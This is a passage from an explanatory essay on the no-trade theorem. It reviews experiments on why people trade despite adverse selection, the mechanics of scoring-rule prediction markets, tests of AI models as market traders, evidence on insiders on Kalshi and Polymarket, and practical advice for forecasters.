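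We shouldn't expect trade to fall to zero. About a tenth of pairs still traded at the end when both traders had the same information, so private information cannot explain those trades. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that some students disagreed about how to read the clues, made errors, experimented, or traded out of boredom because there was nothing else to do.

In *No trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2011) removed the noise as well. A buyer and a seller each saw a number, and the two numbers together determined the asset's exact value, so there was no risk to share. They still traded between 19% and 35% of the time, depending on how the numbers determined the value and how the players set the price.

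The sellers usually lost points as a result. In an earlier version of the paper, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) report results for 86 Princeton students who played 20 rounds each. In one treatment the asset was worth the average of the two numbers, and the seller named a price that the buyer could accept or refuse. The sellers would have gained 13.9 points a round if every buyer had accepted. But buyers with high numbers were the most likely to accept, and the sellers lost an average of 4.6 points per sale.

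Eyster and colleagues argue that cursedness can explain this result but overconfidence cannot, because everyone was told in the instructions exactly what the numbers meant. This seems right, but a seller who expected buyers to accept at random would make the same mistake, so the experiment does not distinguish cursedness from limited depth of reasoning. Carrillo and Palfrey find that a model with cursed beliefs explains only some of the behavior.

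### Swapping red and blue objects

Magnani and Oprea (2026), in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, designed an experiment to measure several errors separately. They recruited 250 people online and matched them in pairs. One player in each pair had a red object and the other a blue one. One color, chosen at random, was worth $10 and the other $2. Each player got a private clue about which color was worth more, which was right 70% of the time. The players then decided whether to swap. If both agreed, they exchanged objects and each paid a $2 fee.

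Suppose you hold the red object and your clue points to blue. If you consider only your own clue, you expect a swap to gain you $8 with probability 0.7 and lose you $8 with probability 0.3, which is an average gain of $3.20, or $1.20 after the $2 fee. But the other player, who holds blue, has most reason to agree if their clue points to red. The two clues then cancel out and each object is equally likely to be the valuable one, so you pay the $2 fee for a swap with an average gain of zero. Risk aversion can't explain a swap either, since both objects are equally risky.

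Magnani and Oprea consider three errors that could lead to a swap:

- incomplete reasoning, or ignoring what the other player's agreement reveals, as a cursed player does;
- inattention, or giving your own clue more weight than the other player's equally good clue;
- imprecision, or choosing partly at random.

Each participant made six decisions. Two were about what to do if they saw only their own clue, one for each clue they might receive. Four were about what to do if they saw both players' clues, one for each possible pair. When both clues favored swapping, either choice was rational, so that decision reveals little. The other five decisions were as follows.

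| Own clue favors | Other player's clue favors | Share who chose to swap | Errors that could lead to a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| swapping | not shown | 66% | all three |
| swapping | keeping | 32% | inattention, imprecision |
| keeping | swapping | 18% | imprecision |
| keeping | not shown | 10–20% | imprecision |
| keeping | keeping | 10–20% | imprecision |

In the baseline decision (first row), two-thirds of participants chose to swap. The decision in the second row described the situation in which a rational player would expect the swap to go through, so participants no longer had to infer anything from the other player's agreement. The share who swapped fell by 34 percentage points. In the third row, the evidence was as balanced as in the second, but the participant's own clue favored keeping the object. The share fell by another 14 points, which Magnani and Oprea attribute to the extra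 weight people give their own clues.

These differences are minimum estimates, because someone who makes two errors may swap in both of the decisions being compared. Magnani and Oprea estimate that between 33% and 54% of participants reasoned incompletely and between 14% and 32% were inattentive. They classify 33% as imprecise, because these participants swapped at least once when their own clue favored keeping. Many participants made more than one of these errors.

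Misunderstanding of the game does not seem to explain the swapping, since participants who answered every comprehension question correctly the first time swapped slightly more often in the baseline. Incomplete reasoning was also just as common among people who expected the other player to do well on an IQ test, which is evidence against the idea that people swap because they think poorly of others and expect them to choose at random.

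Swapping could be sensible if enough other people choose at random, since their agreement then reveals less. But given how the participants played, someone whose clue favored swapping still lost about 30 cents on average by agreeing.

Magnani and Oprea also fitted a model of the three errors to the data. In this model, incomplete reasoning alone would make everyone whose clue favored swapping agree to swap, imprecision alone would make about half of them agree, and inattention alone would have no effect. But removing incomplete reasoning while leaving the other errors in place would lower trade by only about 6 percentage points. Teaching people to ask why the other side wants to trade might therefore reduce trade less than the baseline result suggests.

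### Testing overconfidence

In a second set of six decisions, the accuracy of each player's clue depended on their score on a short IQ test. Clues were right half the time for a score of zero and 92% of the time for a perfect score. Participants took the test after making their decisions, but predicted their own score and another participant's beforehand. An overconfident player should trade more in this set. If you think your clue is right 75% of the time and the other player's 60% of the time, and the clues conflict, a swap seems to give you a 2/3 chance of gaining and an expected profit of about 67 cents after the fee.

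When the clues conflicted and the participant's own clue favored swapping, the share who swapped rose from 32% to 50%, though it hardly changed in the baseline decision. Many participants were also overconfident, as 40% expected to outscore the other player and only 22% expected to do worse. But those who expected a larger advantage gave their own clue no more extra weight than others did. Magnani and Oprea conclude that people paid more attention to their own clue because it depended on their own skill, whether or not they thought they were more skilled.

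In an earlier experiment, they had attributed the same pattern to overconfidence without asking participants what they believed. The new result is therefore a reason for caution when inferring beliefs from trades, but it doesn't rule out overconfidence in general. Their model suggests that participants' beliefs about the accuracy of their clues depended only weakly on their beliefs about their own ability, so many participants may not have connected the two. The experiment also does not measure attention directly, and the model's estimated increase in the weight participants gave their own clues is not statistically significant.

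The field evidence for overconfidence comes mainly from individual investors. In a 1999 study of accounts at a discount broker, Terrance Odean excluded trades that investors might have made to raise cash, rebalance their portfolios or reduce their taxes. The remaining trades lost money even before transaction costs. Overconfidence could explain these losses, but so could a failure to ask why someone was willing to take the other side. In 2008, Brad Barber and Odean found that individual investors are more likely to buy shares that have recently attracted attention, which suggests that attention matters outside the laboratory too. Brokerage records show what people bought and sold but not what they privately knew or believed, so they provide much stronger evidence that people trade badly than of why they do.

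### Stakes and experience

The obvious objection to the swap experiment is that participants had little reason to think hard. Only a fifth of them could receive a bonus, and it depended on one of twelve tasks chosen at random. If the tasks were equally likely, any one game had about a 1 in 60 chance of counting, so a 30-cent mistake in the game cost half a cent on average. Participants who scored at or above the median on the IQ test swapped slightly more often in the baseline than the whole group. Magnani and Oprea suggest that people may be deliberately saving effort. If so, larger stakes might reduce the errors.

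Doron Sonsino and colleagues ran a betting game in which players who reason through several steps should refuse to bet. They found that people bet often and learned only slowly. Ylva Søvik repeated the game with higher stakes and had players say in advance what they would do for each possible signal. According to Angrisani and colleagues, Søvik's players bet much less and behaved as if they could follow two to four steps of reasoning. This is some evidence that higher stakes help, but Søvik changed more than the stakes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the money.

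The swap experiment also gave no feedback, so it shows how people reason about an unfamiliar problem, not what they would learn from losing money. The other experiments' results on learning are mixed. The London students nearly stopped trading when there was little noise, but Carrillo and Palfrey found little improvement even though players found out the other side's number after each round.

Eyster and Rabin describe an even more persistent error. Participants bid for a company whose value to its owner was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and which was worth 50% more to the bidder. Only the owner knew the value, and the owner accepted any bid above it. If the owner accepts a bid of 0.60, the company is worth 0.30 to the owner on average, and so only 0.45 to the bidder. Every positive bid loses money on average, so a rational bidder offers nothing. In one version, participants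 played 20 times and saw their payoffs after every round, but the average bid fell only from 0.57 to 0.55.

*Trading by Professional Traders* (Cipriani, De Filippis and colleagues, 2020) compared traders and portfolio managers from the City of London with undergraduates, who have had far less practice. In an experimental market where participants received private clues about an asset's dividends, the professionals kept prices closer to the asset's value and, as a group, used the clues better.

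The professionals also did better in a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If it is common knowledge that everyone is rational, all the players choose zero. The professionals chose lower numbers than the students, at least partly because they expected other professionals to reason well. They did no better than the students on tests of cognitive ability, and neither group was overconfident, so Cipriani and colleagues suggest that the professionals had learned on the job.

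This makes it plausible that experience reduces errors of reasoning, and that results from students and online participants overstate how common these errors are among professionals. But the comparison does not test the no-trade theorem, because in each period half of the participants had to pay a fee on every unit of the asset they still held at the end, which gave them a good reason to sell to the others.

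## What the theorem means for prediction markets and forecasters

A prediction market lets people trade contracts on questions such as whether a candidate will win an election. A typical contract pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 70 cents amounts to a forecast of roughly 70%. The traders fund the payouts. *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) describes how Polymarket, one of the two largest platforms, matches someone willing to pay 70 cents for YES with someone willing to pay 30 cents for NO. The platform holds their combined dollar until the answer is known, then gives it to the winner. Before fees, the traders' gains and losses sum to zero.

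Few people seem to use prediction markets for insurance. According to *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026), these markets have so far been too illiquid for that, and people who want to hedge use ordinary options and futures. A market's forecast is useful only if people with information trade, and they have little reason to trade unless someone loses money to them. The loser can be a sponsor who wants the forecast, or other bettors who make mistakes.

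### A sponsor who pays for the forecast

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market of the first kind, using what he called a logarithmic market scoring rule. The market maker is a program that will sell or buy back shares at any time. If traders hold q₁ YES shares and q₂ NO shares, the program calculates a cost function

C = b · ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

and anyone who trades pays the resulting change in C. The current price of YES is

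e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)),

which rises as people buy YES and always lies between 0 and 1. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how many shares it takes to move the price.

Suppose b is 100, the price starts at 50%, and a trader believes the chance of YES is 80%. The trader should buy until the price reaches 80%, because every share up to that point costs less than the trader thinks it is worth. This takes about 139 shares and costs $91.63. The trader makes $47.00 if the answer is yes and loses $91.63 if it is no. If the 80% is right, the expected gain is 0.8 × 47.00 − 0.2 × 91.63, or about $19.30. Buying fewer or more shares would lower the expected gain, so someone who considers only this trade does best by moving the price to their honest estimate.

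A trader who moves the price of the correct answer from p to r earns b · ln(r/p). When several people trade in turn, the intermediate prices cancel out, and the sponsor pays only for the total change from the first price to the last. With b = 100 and a starting price of 50%, the sponsor loses at most 100 · ln 2, or about $69, which happens if the price of the correct answer rises to 100%. A larger b rewards traders more but raises the sponsor's maximum loss in proportion.

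The sponsor knowingly accepts an expected loss in exchange for information, so all the traders can expect to gain, even if they share a prior. Prices in Milgrom and Stokey's market could adjust to news without any trade, but in the sponsored market the price moves only when someone trades, and a trader with private information gets paid for moving it.

Some evidence suggests that the design works. In a randomized experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that markets with this rule were more accurate than markets in which traders had to find one another. The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the subsidy and how much from never having to wait for a counterparty.

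### Whether the price reaches the truth

Paying traders does not guarantee that the price will reflect everything they know. Suppose two traders each see a different toss of a fair coin, and a contract pays $1 if the tosses match. Together they know whether the tosses match, but each alone sees a 50% chance of a match, whichever side came up. If the price is 50 cents, neither has a reason to trade, so the price never moves.

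If the contract instead pays only when both coins land heads, trading does reveal the traders' information. The first trader moves the price to 50 cents after seeing heads and to zero after seeing tails. The second trader works out the first toss from the price and moves the price to the correct value.

In 2012, Michael Ostrovsky identified the contracts for which such a deadlock is impossible, and called them separable. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) explains that a contract is separable if there is no prior under which every trader's estimate equals the same price while the contract's value remains uncertain. Ostrovsky proved that if rational traders share a prior and the contract is separable, the price in a scoring-rule market ends up at the true value in every equilibrium. This holds for any starting price, even if traders plan ahead and temporarily hide what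 they know. If the contract is not separable, the price can get stuck under some priors.

Galanis tested how well AI systems reason in such markets. Each market had three AI traders, a scoring rule with b = 100, and a contract that depended on three signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. Every contract was separable, so perfectly rational traders would have found the right answer every time. The table shows the four versions, with prices in cents.

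| Difficulty | Contract pays if | Each trader sees | Actual signals | YES price after each trader, with perfect reasoning | Median final price of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two signals are yes | one signal | yes, yes, yes | 75, 100, 100 | nearly 100 |
| Medium | all three are yes | one signal | yes, yes, no | 25, 50, 0 | nearly 100 |
| Hard | all three are yes | one signal | yes, yes, yes | 25, 50, 100 | 73 |
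| Very hard | exactly two are yes | the other two traders' signals | yes, yes, yes | 50, 50, 0 | 50 |

In the hardest version, traders have to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first trader sees two yes signals and sets the price at 50 cents. Everyone can then infer that the second and third signals are not both no, since the first trader would have set the price at zero if they were. If the third signal were no, the second trader could work out all three signals and would move the price to 0 or 100. The second trader leaves it at 50, so the third trader can infer that the third signal is yes. All three signals are therefore yes, and the contract pays nothing.

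Galanis ran these 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and two small open-weight models. Teams with higher scores on general AI benchmarks did better on average, mainly because fewer of their markets ended with a high probability on the wrong answer. Letting the traders post public comments made no detectable difference.

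In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the right answer more often in the three easier versions, but not in the hardest. In that version, more prices ended near 50 cents and fewer ended close to the wrong answer. Galanis compares this with experiments in which most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about others. Newer models have since come out, so these results may understate what AI traders can now do.

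Better AI traders might also change which information gets into prices. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, November 2026) models investors who each have some private information and access to the same public data. More capable AI systems can infer more from the public data, so they give their private information less weight when they trade. In one calculation, this makes prices 16% less precise as a guide to private information. But investors who are worse at analyzing public data learn more from prices, because prices now reflect the AI systems' analysis.

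### Bettors who pay by mistake

Most of the money on the large platforms comes from bettors, not sponsors. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) studied 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, and compared "single-name" markets, which concern one company or person, with "broad-based" markets on things like inflation or the S&P 500. A few insiders may know the outcome of a single-name market, while hardly anyone can know where the S&P 500 will close tomorrow.

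Traders in one single-name market bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bought NO. The market makers still made $29,274. Other people had bought 518,000 YES contracts at an average of 19 cents each, and when Bezos did not attend, the makers' gains on those contracts exceeded their losses on 370,000 NO contracts.

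The gap between buying and selling prices could not have protected the makers by itself. In the earlier example, the dealer had to quote ten cents above and below the middle price when 20% of customers were informed. On Kalshi, quotes are on average about three cents from the middle price, which at a price of 50 cents covers the makers' losses only if no more than 6% of customers are informed. Yet makers earned more per contract in single-name markets, where insiders are a bigger threat. In the table, a taker is a customer who accepts a maker's posted offer.

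| | Single-name | Broad-based |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' profit per contract | 1.91 cents | 0.82 cents |
| Contracts on which makers gained | 63.4% | 53.9% |
| Contracts on which the taker bought YES | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Contracts for which the answer was yes | 32.5% | 39.1% |
| Average overpricing of YES | 4.5 points | 0.2 points |

Takers in single-name markets paid too much for YES at every price. When YES cost between 40 and 50 cents, the contract resolved YES only 37% of the time. The profit figures exclude fees and are calculated as if makers hold their contracts until the outcome. Makers' fees are at most 0.44 cents a contract, too little to cancel the single-name profit. Bartlett and O'Hara find that makers in similar Polymarket markets held 92% of their positions until the outcome.

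A trader who exploited the overpricing by only selling YES would have earned $9.91 million in the single-name markets, compared with $4.58 million for makers who traded both ways, but those earnings would have varied more than three times as much from market to market. In the worst fifth of markets for this strategy, the answer was always yes, and some of the buyers probably knew it would be. The overpricing has grown along with the volume of trade, so there is no sign yet that bettors as a group are learning.

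Kalshi's records don't show why people overpay. Cursed reasoning would explain the overpayment, since a cursed buyer doesn't ask why someone is selling. But people may also enjoy betting that something will happen, or be too optimistic. Any of these would be enough to let informed traders profit.

The best evidence on which traders make prices accurate comes from Polymarket. In *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung analyzed 1.7 million accounts that traded $13.7 billion between 2023 and 2025. Gómez-Cram summarizes the findings in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*. About 3% of accounts make persistent profits and are responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. The majority produce most of the volume but don't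 improve accuracy, and their losses fund the informed minority's profits.

LeCompte's *Wisdom of a Few?* reports that only 44% of the traders it classed as skilled remained so in later data. The rest had therefore either been lucky or lost their edge. But if the classification reflected only luck, we would expect only about 3% to qualify again, so much of the skill seems to be real.

### The insider dilemma

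Insiders bring information to a prediction market, but if other bettors fear trading against them, the money that attracts insiders may disappear. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, starts from the extreme case in which it is common knowledge that one trader always knows what a contract will pay. Nobody else should accept that trader's offers, even if their priors differ, because they would be betting against someone who knows the answer.

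Galanis proves that a much less well-informed insider can have the same effect. Suppose a scientist at a drug company would learn from some trial results that the company is worth more than a certain amount, and from others that it is worth less. The scientist's estimate must differ between the two cases, whatever their prior. Other people don't know which results the scientist has seen, so the estimate can't be common knowledge. Galanis shows that, if the asset pays a different amount in every state, such an insider is necessary and sufficient to rule out trade under every set of priors.

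This result uses a strict definition of trade, in which everyone's exact estimate is common knowledge. Milgrom and Stokey require only common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade. An insider who is known to be very optimistic might want to buy at a moderate price whatever the trial results, and a pessimist could knowingly sell to the insider.

Trade can also restart once the insider has revealed something. Suppose an expert would know if an oil well were completely dry. Once the expert's behavior shows that it isn't, the others no longer have to worry that the expert knows it is dry, and people with different priors can go back to betting on how much oil there is.

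Known cases of insider trading on Kalshi have not driven the other bettors away. Bartlett and O'Hara found no collapse in trading over about two and a half years, although makers can lose badly in individual markets. In one market, traders bet on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. An executive said "Warner Brothers" and the YES price jumped. Traders who had read the rules closely bought NO, an informed trade that needed no inside information, and makers lost $75,754.

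In April 2026, American prosecutors brought the first criminal case over insider trading in a prediction market. They accused an Army master sergeant of using classified information to bet on a covert operation. In May they charged a Google engineer who allegedly made about $1.2 million betting on the company's unpublished search rankings. Several bills in Congress would restrict such trading, but they differ on whether to ban all use of nonpublic information or only use that breaches a duty to keep it confidential.

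Macey and Enriques oppose a general ban. They argue that trading on superior information "usually improves the only product the market creates", its forecast, and that existing law already covers breaches of confidence. They would instead keep exchanges from listing contracts whose outcome a trader could influence. They model this rule on life insurance law, which forbids people from insuring a stranger's life because it would give them a reason to want the stranger dead.

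One argument for tighter rules is fairness, since insiders profit at the expense of uninformed bettors. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir add in *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) that uneven rules encourage insiders to trade on Polymarket, where they face fewer legal constraints than on Kalshi. Kalshi bars anyone with access to nonpublic information about a contract's subject from trading that contract, whereas a rule based only on breach of duty would let Bezos bet on his own plans.

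Bartlett and O'Hara take no side, but their evidence bears on both arguments. If bettors keep playing despite the insiders, a ban is less necessary to keep the market going. But if they do so because they don't realize whom they are betting against, the fairness objection is stronger. The dilemma is milder in a market with a scoring rule, because the sponsor's program keeps trading with anyone and its loss is limited.

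### Advice for forecasters

Whether you should accept a bet depends partly on why the other side wants it. Suppose you think the chance of YES is 60%, and someone offers to sell you a YES contract for 50 cents. At that estimate, your expected profit is 10 cents. Now suppose one in five of the people who might make an offer know the answer, and the rest are equally likely to sell YES or NO. You would then be offered YES 40% of the time if the answer is yes and 60% of the time if it is no. Multiplying your 60:40 odds by these chances gives 24:24, so your estimate should fall to 50% and your expected profit to zero. If only one in twenty know the answer, your estimate should fall to about 58%, and the bet is still worth taking.

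This calculation assumes that your evidence is independent of theirs, but it shows why a counterparty's willingness to trade is evidence. How much weight to give it depends on what the counterparty could know and why else they might trade. A scoring-rule program accepts every trade, so its acceptance isn't evidence, though the price set by earlier traders is. A person who is hedging, or who always bets on their own team, is a safer counterparty than a stranger with no obvious motive. If you can't think of any reason for the offer except that the other person knows something, it is usually better to decline.

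The direction of trading is most informative when a few people could know the answer. Bartlett and O'Hara looked at periods of very one-sided trading in which YES cost between 30 and 70 cents. In single-name markets, the answer was yes 35.9% of the time after mostly YES buying and 22.0% after mostly NO buying. In broad-based markets the figures were 50.0% and 50.2%, so the direction of trading didn't help predict the answer. A forecaster who sees a rush of buying should therefore move further on a question about a chief executive's resignation than on one about the price of bitcoin. The single-name figures are also some reason to discount a popular YES contract somewhat, even when nobody seems to have inside information.

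Low volume alone is not a reason to dismiss a price. People who agree on what the evidence means have no reason to trade, and the price can respond to news without trades. High volume doesn't guarantee accuracy, since most of the volume on Polymarket comes from accounts that don't make its prices more accurate.

But a lack of trading may also mean that nobody has bothered to correct the price. Tsang and Yang find that in the early months of Polymarket's 2024 presidential election market, a given amount of buying moved the price about fifty times as much as it did by October, and the combined price of YES and NO strayed further from $1. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* found that prices for tennis matches on the betting exchange Betfair became less accurate when fewer people took part.

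A forecaster can assess a thinly traded price by checking how far a modest order would move it, whether the prices of all the possible answers add up to about $1, and whether the price has reacted to recent news. If the price passes these checks, a forecaster who disagrees with it should first look for what other people might know.
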